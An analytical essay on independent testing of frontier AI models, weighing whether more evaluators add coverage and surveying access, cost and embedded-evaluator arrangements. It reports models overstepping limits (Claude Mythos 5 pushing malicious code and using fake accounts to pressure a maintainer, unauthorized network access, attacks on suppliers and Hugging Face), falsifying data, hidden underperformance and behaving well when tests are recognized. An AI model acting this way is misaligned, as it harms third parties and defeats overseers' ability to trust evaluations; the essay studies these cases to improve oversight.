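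A critic in the comments saw the falling acceptance rate as a warning. As the field gains money and prestige, the critic argued, it attracts people who want a well-paid job in machine learning and learn to look like good candidates, so more applicants need not mean more good researchers. The critic thought the typical participant had become worse at thinking about AI risk. Kidd answered that technical ability had steadily risen by every measure MATS used, including mentor ratings. They may both be right, since they were judging different skills. Evaluation needs both, because it takes programming skill to make RepliBench's tasks run reliably and an understanding of the danger to decide which tasks would matter.

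More recently, two organizations that support people entering the field said one of its largest shortages was of managers, operations staff and founders. That strengthens West's objection, because a new evaluation group would then employ some of the people that existing groups find hardest to hire. The new group could still be worth starting if it gave enough of Hobbhahn's rejected applicants useful work.

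## The case that later growth was specialization and useful competition

A new evaluation group needs managers and operations staff, who are already scarce, so its founders should be able to explain why an existing group could not do the same work. Apollo Research tried to do this in its May 2023 announcement. It wrote that it would concentrate on deception and the skills deception requires, while ARC Evals was investigating a wide range of abilities. It called its own strategy "narrow and deep" and ARC's "broad and less deep", and considered the two complementary. It also planned to use interpretability from the start, whereas ARC Evals was mostly running behavioral tests.

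Apollo then went further, saying it would have been worth founding even if it had differed from existing groups only in being another team, because it saw value in "multiple somewhat uncorrelated evaluation teams". Unlike the argument from specialization, this reasoning would also justify a group that repeated others' tests, so evidence that later benchmarks overlapped does not refute it.

### What a second team adds

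Suppose a new model has a dangerous flaw, and any competent team that tests it has a 60% chance of noticing. If two teams make their mistakes independently, the chance that both miss the flaw is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, so at least one of them finds it 84% of the time. With three teams the figure is 94%. For n teams, the chance that at least one finds it is:

P = 1 − 0.4ⁿ

Real teams are seldom that independent. They may use the same prompts, hire from the same training program or have only the access the developer allows. If they all miss the same flaws, three teams do no better than one. In an intermediate case, a quarter of flaws are undetectable with the methods everyone uses, and each team finds any other flaw 80% of the time. Each team still finds 60% of all flaws (0.75 × 0.8), but no number of teams can find more than 75%.

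| Teams testing | Independent mistakes | A quarter of flaws invisible to all | Identical blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 72% | 60% |
| 3 | 94% | 74% | 60% |
| 4 | 97% | 75% | 60% |

For two equally good teams, a formula can make Apollo's phrase "somewhat uncorrelated" exact:

P = p + p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)

Here p is each team's chance of finding the flaw, and ρ is the correlation between their results, which is 1 if they always succeed and fail together and 0 if they are independent. When p is 0.6, the second team adds 24 percentage points if ρ is 0, 12 points if ρ is 0.5 (the middle column of the table) and nothing if ρ is 1. The correlation can be negative if the second team deliberately looks where the first is weak. If ρ is −2/3, two teams that each find 60% of flaws will together find all of them.

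A team that tests for a danger nobody else covers adds the full 60 points. It would do more good there than as the second team on another danger, unless the untested danger is less than 40% as important. Even a weak team with a 30% chance of success would add more on the untested danger than a good team would as the second team on another danger.

A second team can also check the first. Suppose that 30% of models have a particular flaw, and that each team detects it in 60% of the models that have it and wrongly reports it in 10% of those that don't. When one team reports the flaw, the chance that it is real is 72%. A second, independent report raises that to 94%, while a clean result from the second team lowers it to 53%. If the first team finds nothing, the chance that the flaw exists is 16%, and a second clean result lowers it to 8%. If the second team copied the first one's method and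 made the same mistakes, its result would leave the chance at 72% or 16%.

Evaluation work helps only if somebody acts on the findings. A reader of Apollo's announcement asked what should happen after a test finds a dangerous ability, and Apollo agreed that the question was neglected.

The 60% figure is invented. Nobody can measure the real figure directly, because the number of flaws that no team found is unknown. The best available check is to compare what different teams found when they tested the same model.

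### Who tests what

Apollo's description of a narrow group beside a broad one fits the field of 2026 fairly well, but ARC Evals' successor, METR, did not become the broad one. METR (2025) listed three lines of work: measuring abilities that could lead to a loss of control, including the ability to automate AI research; studying how well automated monitors watch AI agents; and assessing companies' overall risk. For 2026 it planned to begin work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and to track models' unintended behavior over time.

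The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is now the broadest outside tester and works on every danger in the table below. Other groups, such as Palisade Research, work on some of them.

| Danger | Outside specialist | What AISI does |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous work, including AI research | METR | Tests self-replication and long tasks |
| Deception and hidden aims | Apollo Research | Tests whether agents stay within their instructions |
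| Biological weapons | SecureBio, whose virology questions developers use | Tests models' knowledge and practical help |
| Cyberattack | Irregular, which tests models on real software and hardware | Builds simulated company networks for models to attack |
| Safeguards | Gray Swan, which tests resistance to jailbreaks and hidden instructions | Tries to get past developers' protections |

About three teams evaluate most of these dangers, counting one specialist, AISI and the developer's own staff. A fourth would add only about 4 points if the teams miss things independently, and less than 1 if they share blind spots.

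AISI's work with Apollo supports the argument for specialization. Apollo Research (2024) reported on its first anniversary, when it had 15 full-time staff, that the institute had hired it to build tests for deceptive abilities. The institute was far richer and would have had little reason to buy the tests if it could easily have built them itself. OpenAI had also used Apollo to red-team its fine-tuning service before release, and another AI company had consulted it about the part of its safety policy on deception.

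The same contract weakens the argument from independence, because an evaluator that has another build its tests gains an ability it lacked but also takes on the other's blind spots. Apollo's methods were less distinctive than it had hoped. It published several interpretability papers in its first year, but its attempt at a wholly new method gave mostly negative results, and it was only beginning to explore tests that look inside a model for deception. In 2024, then, Apollo differed from METR more in subject than in method. Both relied heavily on observing models' behavior, so a model that recognizes a test can mislead them both.

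### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Mythos 5

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed whether the company's models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. It judged the risk very low but "not fully negligible". Anthropic released two reviews alongside it, one by its own staff members Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger and one by METR. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low but disputed part of the reasoning.

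METR had seen an unredacted draft and other material, so it could check the argument closely. But reviewers who work mainly from a company's evidence can find a bad inference more easily than a behavior nobody tested for. Two reviews of one report are therefore less useful than two separate sets of tests.

Anthropic also ran its own alignment tests on OpenAI's models that year and compared them with Claude. OpenAI's o3 behaved better overall than Claude Opus 4, although Opus 4 was better at refusing to help with misuse. The overall result is fairly credible because Anthropic had little reason to invent one that favored a competitor. But a competitor's independent tests can still introduce errors. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude models to summarize and score the results, and its setup may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage.

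Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, the outside evaluator METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests, but it sometimes misread complicated instructions and chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but did not have enough hard tasks to establish the upper limit of the model's ability.

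METR's software tasks measured skill and could not have shown how Mythos 5 would treat a stranger. AISI found that out in July, more or less by accident, during a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI left internet access on, as it usually did then, and the model's cyber safeguards were turned off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. In one run it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI reported that no harm resulted.

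AISI and Anthropic both investigated and agreed on much of what had happened. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But they disagreed about why newer Claude models did better. Training may have improved the models, or the models may have become better at recognizing tests. AISI had found that newer models more often remarked that they were being tested. A developer has an obvious reason to prefer the explanation that its training worked, so an outside investigator is especially useful here.

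Another set of incidents, which Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, illustrates both sides of the independence argument. Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed some. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic found the missing transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, while collecting transcripts to share with METR. METR had not found anything itself, but Anthropic checked its records again because an outsider was going to read them.

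All four incidents happened in tests built by one supplier, and they had the same cause. The supplier's setup connected Claude to the open internet, although Claude had been told it was in a simulation without access. A mistake like this can affect every developer that buys tests from the same supplier, and having more customers does not make the supplier's results more reliable.

METR returned to Anthropic's models that autumn. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing their own aims. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, mainly because the models were not capable enough and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling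 out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect an increase in risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, but Claude is far from an independent reviewer because Anthropic made it. METR's October review was more independent, but Jurkovic and her colleagues ran no tests for it. They worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight.

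METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, drew on much more information, including a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

| Model and tester | What the tester examined | What it found | What it disputed |
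|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1: METR, October 2025 | Anthropic's risk report and supporting material | Low risk | Part of Anthropic's reasoning |
| Claude Mythos 5: METR, June 2026 | 38 hard software tasks | Progress roughly on trend, with no upper limit established | Nothing major |
| Claude Mythos 5: AISI, July 2026 | A hacking exercise with internet access | Unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs | Why newer models behaved better |
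| Anthropic's mid-2026 models: METR, October 2026 | Anthropic's written case on misalignment | Low risk, mainly because abilities were limited | Whether the evidence could rule out misalignment |
| Anthropic's mid-2026 models: METR, November 2026 | Internal data on automated research | Low risk of catastrophe | Whether the models had stayed below the warning threshold |

METR and AISI did different work on Mythos 5 and learned different things, which is consistent with the argument for specialization. AISI discovered how the model behaved while testing its hacking ability, so the findings did not divide neatly by subject. A third group repeating METR's software tasks would probably have missed the fake accounts.

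### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and rated it "Critical" for cyberattack, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations of more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehavior. OpenAI also acknowledged that Astra's written reasoning gave monitors less information. When testers told the model to underperform, it could do so without detection.

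Two outside teams tested Astra's alignment. AISI put it in simulated environments and found that it sometimes went beyond its task, for example by attacking suppliers of open-source software. It did so in up to 12% of cases when its instructions left unclear whether it could use the internet. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that the model still did so in a minority of cases when the limits were explicit. Apollo Research looked for subtler misbehavior in a mock research project, where Astra gave data false labels 0.17% of the time, much less often than Sol.

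Apollo's figure is a good argument for having specialist testers. At that rate, a tester who ran the task 200 times would have a 71% chance of seeing no falsification, and would need about 1,760 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A group that tests for everything is unlikely to run one task that many times.

The two teams' results are compatible with OpenAI's claim of improvement, because a model can misbehave less often than its predecessor and still misbehave too often. But the results are more worrying than the claim alone. The news outlet Transformer described a model with dangerous cyber abilities that researchers could neither understand nor confidently control, and stressed that it was remarkably good at recognizing tests. If Astra behaved well because it recognized a test, OpenAI, AISI and Apollo could all have been fooled, and their agreement would be weaker evidence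 than it seems.

The cyber results show more clearly what a second team adds on the same subject. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes how the firm tested the model on 226 challenges against current software and hardware, with no planted weaknesses. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for Sol:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
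| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database, a browser component and an up-to-date mobile device. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but had not succeeded against fully hardened targets. Irregular's difficulty labels predicted performance poorly, since both models did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones.

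AISI tested Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it spent five months designing, building and securing. It built the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier AISI networks contained a deliberate weakness for models to find, but this one had none. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that AISI wanted to know whether a model could discover its own way in.

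Sol failed every attempt, and Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI tested shortly before its November release, succeeded in all 12. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the typical successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its networks before.

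AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the models a head start. The results therefore do not show that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a real company.

Irregular and AISI appear to disagree about whether Astra can defeat a hardened target because they tested different things. An attacker can often get into a network by combining small weaknesses in how its parts connect, even if each product in it is secure. Irregular's hardest targets may also have been better protected than AISI's network, and they had no setup error. Reading only Irregular's results might make someone too confident in the security of well-run company networks, while reading only AISI's might lead them to think that nothing could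 keep the model out.

The two tests also give different impressions of how quickly the models improved. The success rate on AISI's network went from zero with Sol to 100% of completed runs with Astra, while Irregular's overall rate rose from 15% to 38%. An all-or-nothing test makes steady progress look like a sudden leap, so officials judging how urgent the problem is also need figures like Irregular's.

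| Tester | What it tested in Astra | What it found | Where it differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Alignment, monitoring, cyber and more | Better aligned than Sol but harder to monitor | |
| AISI, before release | Staying within limits | Simulated attacks outside the task, up to 12% of the time | Less reassuring than OpenAI's overall claim |
| Apollo Research | Deception | False data labels 0.17% of the time | Supports the claim of improvement |
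| Irregular | Attacks on real products | 86 of 226 challenges solved | No success against fully hardened targets |
| AISI, published in December | An attack on a hardened network | Success in all 11 completed runs | Supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating |

AISI's December result confirmed a rating that OpenAI had already given. A government's confirmation is useful because developers can gain from making their models sound powerful. AISI also had partners that most evaluators would struggle to recruit, including the country's cybersecurity agency.

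The same test suggests that the field needs a steady supply of new tests. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to remain unsolved "for a lot longer", but the models solved it the first time the institute used it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had solved an easier AISI network in April. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attacks. METR had run out of hard software tasks for Mythos 5 in June. When tests become too easy this quickly, a group that can build difficult new ones adds more than the headcount would suggest.

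### Evaluators who need a developer's permission

Competition can also make evaluators worse. Developers choose who tests their unreleased models, so they may replace a harsh evaluator with a gentler one, and each new evaluator gives them another option. Apollo Research recognized part of this problem in 2023, when it wrote that charging for audits while trying to maximize profit would create "obvious perverse incentives", and that ideally philanthropic or public money would pay for everything. It has since become a for-profit company with a public mission.

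If three independent teams each have a 60% chance of finding a flaw, there is a 94% chance that at least one finds it, but also a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³) that at least one misses it and gives the model a clean report. A developer that could hire all three and publish only the most flattering report would therefore usually have a clean one to publish. More evaluators help the public only if the developer cannot choose which results are published.

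Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that even METR, the best-known evaluator, fails as a check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar connections would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR. The article appeared soon after Anthropic had promised to give evaluators access similar to that of its own employees.

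METR's record is the best reply to the charge that evaluators mainly try to please the companies they evaluate. Since early 2026 it has criticized Anthropic's reasoning several times without losing its access. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* said that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR's October review was just as blunt. Anthropic could have vetoed that review or redacted any part of it, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

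The record does not fully answer Gyges, though. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low in October 2025, October 2026 and November 2026. METR may well have been right, but its agreement means Anthropic has had little chance to show how it would treat an evaluator that called one of its models too dangerous to use. METR is also unusually well known, so dropping it would be embarrassing, and a new evaluator would not have that protection. We hear less from evaluators that lost access, or never got it, than from those that kept it.

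Anthropic has also controlled what METR can show other people. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely and listed the important evidence it had to leave out, but readers and other evaluators cannot check much of its reasoning.

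Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, sees this lack of openness as a bigger problem than a shortage of auditors. She values outside evaluators, but thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" when there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could check, and it is hard to tell whether training has made their models safer or only taught them to do well on the tests. If she is right, evaluators who see the same private evidence and use the same unproven methods are closer to the last column of the first table than to its first column. Publishing the evidence would let people look for mistakes without a developer's permission, and they would be more independent than another evaluator whose access depends on the same company.

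## What limited testing: access, time, money or people

A new evaluator can bring people, ideas and sometimes money, but it cannot give itself permission to test an unreleased model, and it cannot postpone the release. If testing is limited by lack of permission, a new evaluator adds little, however good its staff are. Much of the dispute about evaluators that formed later therefore depends on what was in short supply, and when.

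Suppose a developer gives outsiders eight team-weeks with a new model, and each set of tests takes two team-weeks to run. The outsiders can run four sets at most. If only three good sets exist, somebody who builds a fourth increases the testing by a third. If six exist, a seventh helps only if it is better than one of the four that the testers would otherwise have chosen. An extra team with no new tests of its own adds nothing in either case. In general, the number of sets that outsiders run is:

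R = min(W/w, S)

Here W is the total time the developer allows, w is the time one set takes, and S is the number of sets worth running. An entrant can raise S but not W. In practice these limits are less rigid, because a skilled team gets more done in a week.

### Permission to test

In the early years, outsiders tested unreleased models because a company offered them the chance. Barnes told Filan in July 2024 that companies had variously given METR free use of their models, permission to fine-tune one, or help from an internal researcher. Some had shared an early model to help METR develop its methods, without expecting a pre-release evaluation.

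Companies also wanted more than METR was ready to provide. When they asked it to run an evaluation, METR would reply that it was still working out which evaluations were worth running but could do a few as practice. A competent group with a finished service might therefore have found customers.

Staff at Anthropic and METR later argued about this online. An Anthropic employee thought that no outside organization could yet do a strong audit, and pointed out that Anthropic had promised to fund new evaluators. Someone from METR agreed that it was somewhat short of capacity and could not promise to test every leading company's models at short notice. METR also did not want to discourage anyone from founding a competitor. But the METR writer thought companies' reluctance to share access and information was the bigger obstacle, especially for work that takes little labor, such as commenting on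 a safety policy or placing one observer inside a company. Both writers emphasized a shortage that the other's organization could fix. METR's admission of limited capacity is credible because it was awkward to make, and it suggests that there was still room for another tester.

Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI promised the British government's taskforce deep access in September 2023, and at least two of them had given British testers access by early 2025. Open Philanthropy noted in its call for proposals that the British and American institutes had tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. It mentioned no DeepMind model, but it was listing tests that used benchmarks it had funded, so the omission is only weak evidence that DeepMind had not given access.

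Whether the access was deep is less clear. Open Philanthropy warned that limited time and access led to "rushed and uncertain" results, citing the two institutes' joint test and METR's preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o1-preview. Governments had little power to demand more. Barnes thought President Biden's executive order made companies report the results of tests they had run, but doubted that it could make them run any. Leicht observed that no jurisdiction required a new model to achieve particular evaluation results before release, and that developers could promote findings that suited them by choosing who got access.

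By early 2026 METR, an outside nonprofit, had much better access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They also provided the models' raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers. METR had been dealing with two of those companies for about three years, and a newcomer could not have expected the same treatment.

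### Days instead of weeks

OpenAI had outsiders test GPT-4 for at most about seven months before its release in March 2023, and any one group probably had much less time. METR's 2026 assessment of the four companies covered a four-week window.

That July, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios named neither the testers nor the models, so the change may not have affected everyone. Researchers also often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and they quickly reached the developer's cap on its use.

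A cap matters more as tests get longer. When AISI tested GPT-6 Astra on its simulated company network, a typical successful run took 42.6 hours. Only two such runs fit back to back in a five-day window, so a tester who wants eleven must run several at the same time, which a cap may prevent.

Tests for rare behavior have a similar problem. Catching data falsification as rare as Astra's takes about 1,760 runs. If each run takes ten minutes and the connection allows ten runs at once, the job takes 29 hours. It takes 88 hours if three teams share the connection equally and 117 hours, almost five days, if a fourth joins. The fourth team slows the other three without increasing the total amount of testing.

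Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that short testing windows, limited connections and expensive benchmarks all feel "downstream" of one problem, which is that companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on their good side. This is convincing for the windows and connections, which a developer could change immediately, but less so for the benchmarks, because somebody would have to pay for them even if testers had a legal right to access.

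A longer window before release would not have solved everything either. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint (the finished version of the model) shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo gave three reasons why this was too late or too narrow:

- A model can do harm inside the company long before the public gets it, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor.
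- The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and on how it responds to warnings, which a test of the model alone does not cover.
- Models increasingly recognize tests.

Apollo's main example was the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's models attacked it in July 2026 during safety testing, well before outsiders could have examined a final checkpoint. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was trying to become an embedded evaluator, with staff working inside a developer. The example is still strong because more days to test the final checkpoint could not have prevented an attack that had already happened.

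### What a test costs

Barnes told Filan that the most realistic test of a dangerous ability might be a task that takes several weeks and uses thousands or tens of thousands of dollars of computing. METR instead wanted many shorter tasks, so that one lucky or unlucky run would matter less. Some long tests have cost less to run. A typical successful attack on AISI's network cost less than $500, although AISI had spent five months preparing the network.

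Some tests are expensive to build however well the work is organized. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that somebody had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models must find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Forty flaws would cost $2 million to $4 million, near the top of Open Philanthropy's typical funding range for an entire project. One AI company suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. AISI's hacking exercise that July, in which a model with internet access attacked a real software project, illustrates the risk of this.

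Established evaluators still wanted money in late 2025. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) estimated that each of the organization's three lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. Ten months later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced far larger sums for work with a company the developer had chosen. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Together that is at least $400 million a year, about 27 times the $15 million METR had estimated it could use in 2026.

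The companies have not yet spent those expected sums. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay a firm to evaluate it and acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. A lack of money therefore probably held back builders of expensive tests more than it held back testers whom a developer wanted. Independent groups that refuse developers' money, such as METR, gain nothing directly from Anthropic's billion.

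### Too few good tests

More access to models would not help testers who lacked good tests. Apollo Research argued in *The Evals Gap* (November 2024) that the tests needed for rigorous safety claims could outpace the available tests in both number and quality. Apollo had worked with governments and AI companies, and worried that both overestimated how many good tests existed and underestimated how long it took to make one. A single high-quality suite could occupy a small research team full-time for several months.

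Apollo used SWE-bench to illustrate the difficulty. SWE-bench is a set of 2,294 programming problems from real software projects, and companies used it as a rough measure of a model's ability to work alone. Researchers later found that many of the problems were impossible to solve or gave too little information, so a low score could mean that the model was weak or that the problems were flawed. Producing a corrected version meant hiring many skilled engineers to check each problem.

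Apollo also struggled to turn its notable findings from testing o1-preview into firm recommendations for OpenAI. Nobody had settled how much ability was too much, and Apollo could not be sure it had drawn out everything the model could do. Testers had no agreed way to measure how hard they had tried, and no way to establish an upper limit on a model's abilities. Apollo compared this with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Developers search for them before release, yet the public had found one within hours or days of almost every recent launch.

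Apollo's essay estimates that running tests is often only a small part of the total effort, perhaps 10%. Suppose three people spend four months building and checking a suite, or 12 person-months. By Apollo's estimate, running it on one model takes about 1.3 person-months more. Building the suite would then account for 60% of all the work if it stays hard enough to use on six models, and 82% if it becomes too easy after two. A new organization can do most of the building on public models without a developer's help, so waiting for access to unreleased models delays only part of the work.

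Apollo was selling evaluations, so it benefited if people believed there were too few. When Open Philanthropy wrote early in 2025 that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role people expected of them, it was not entirely independent support, because Marius Hobbhahn had commented on drafts and the call recommended Apollo's essay. But Open Philanthropy was offering its own money, and it was specific about what was missing:

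- **Harder tests of dangerous abilities.** Failing an easy test is fair evidence that a model is not dangerous, but passing one does not show that it is. Open Philanthropy wanted tests that could "rule in" a serious risk, with tasks that would take leading human experts days or longer.
- **A science of evaluation.** Researchers could measure what a model did today but struggled to predict what better prompts, extra training or the next version would add.
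- **Ways to test without full access.** Developers will probably guard their models more closely as the models become more dangerous. Open Philanthropy wanted methods that would let outsiders check a model without handling it directly, for instance a proof that the developer had run an agreed test on the right version.

The call also contains good evidence that a group without access can affect pre-release testing. The British and American institutes' tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 included LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and groups of tasks from METR. Open Philanthropy had funded benchmarks through an earlier call in November 2023, and some of them were used in pre-release tests within little more than a year. A benchmark's builders don't need access as long as somebody with access adopts it.

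Those benchmarks were already becoming less useful as models improved. In one comparison covering five LAB-Bench categories, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched or beat humans in two. Leading models scored under 2% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, when it appeared, but OpenAI's o3 had scored 25% by the time of the call.

#### People who can build tests

METR struggled to hire enough machine learning researchers. Barnes told Filan that it was "very bottlenecked" on them because it needed people who knew what a realistic research task looks like and could build one and check that it works. Contractors can check an ordinary programming task, but few people can check one that only a top research engineer could do.

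Small mistakes can ruin such a task. Barnes described a research engineer from Anthropic who scored nothing on one of METR's tasks after spending the whole time on an ambitious idea that failed. A few simple steps would have earned some points. She also imagined a task that worked on a researcher's laptop but became impossible in a data center because a website flagged the model as a bot. Either problem would make the score understate the skill of the person or model being tested.

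Testing has since become harder. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long skilled people take on tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explained that most of the tasks behind this measure had taken human contractors eight hours or less, so it had to build longer ones. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that these horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The paper's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

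At that rate, tasks ten times as long as the models' current limit would stay hard for about a year. But each would take a skilled person about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, so testing their difficulty on even one person would be slow and expensive. METR can estimate the difficulty instead, though this makes the measurement less reliable.

Models are not yet much help in designing evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR asked models to invent new evaluations and that its researchers judged none of them useful. The researchers were judging work in their own field, and other judges might have been more generous. Still, the result suggests that people will have to think up good tests for some time, even though models already match or beat the skilled people METR tested on many coding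 tasks.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, with access like an employee's. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". But in difficult negotiations over the terms, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) explains that the companies feared losing trade secrets to rivals. To judge a risk, though, an evaluator may need information that a company regards as a trade secret.

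Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The team's six members have company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes, but it can require some redactions. It made heavy redactions to METR's assessment three weeks later, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on it.

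On November 16 OpenAI named four evaluators in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They received more limited assignments:

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Six people with employee-like access |
| SecureBio and Accenture | Anthropic | For Accenture, models, their alignment and safeguards | Less access than METR and narrower rights to publish |
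| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Transluce | OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks on site |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Goodfire, an interpretability company | OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

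OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavorable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) described the right to publicly explain the limits of Apollo's work as essential. But Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Apollo can report when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

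Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to have permission to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work existed yet, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements.

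In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fell well short of the access Sam Altman had publicly promised on September 12. He thought OpenAI had plausibly met a weaker promise, the White House Accord, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. He also thought Goodfire's assignment looked a lot like contract work.

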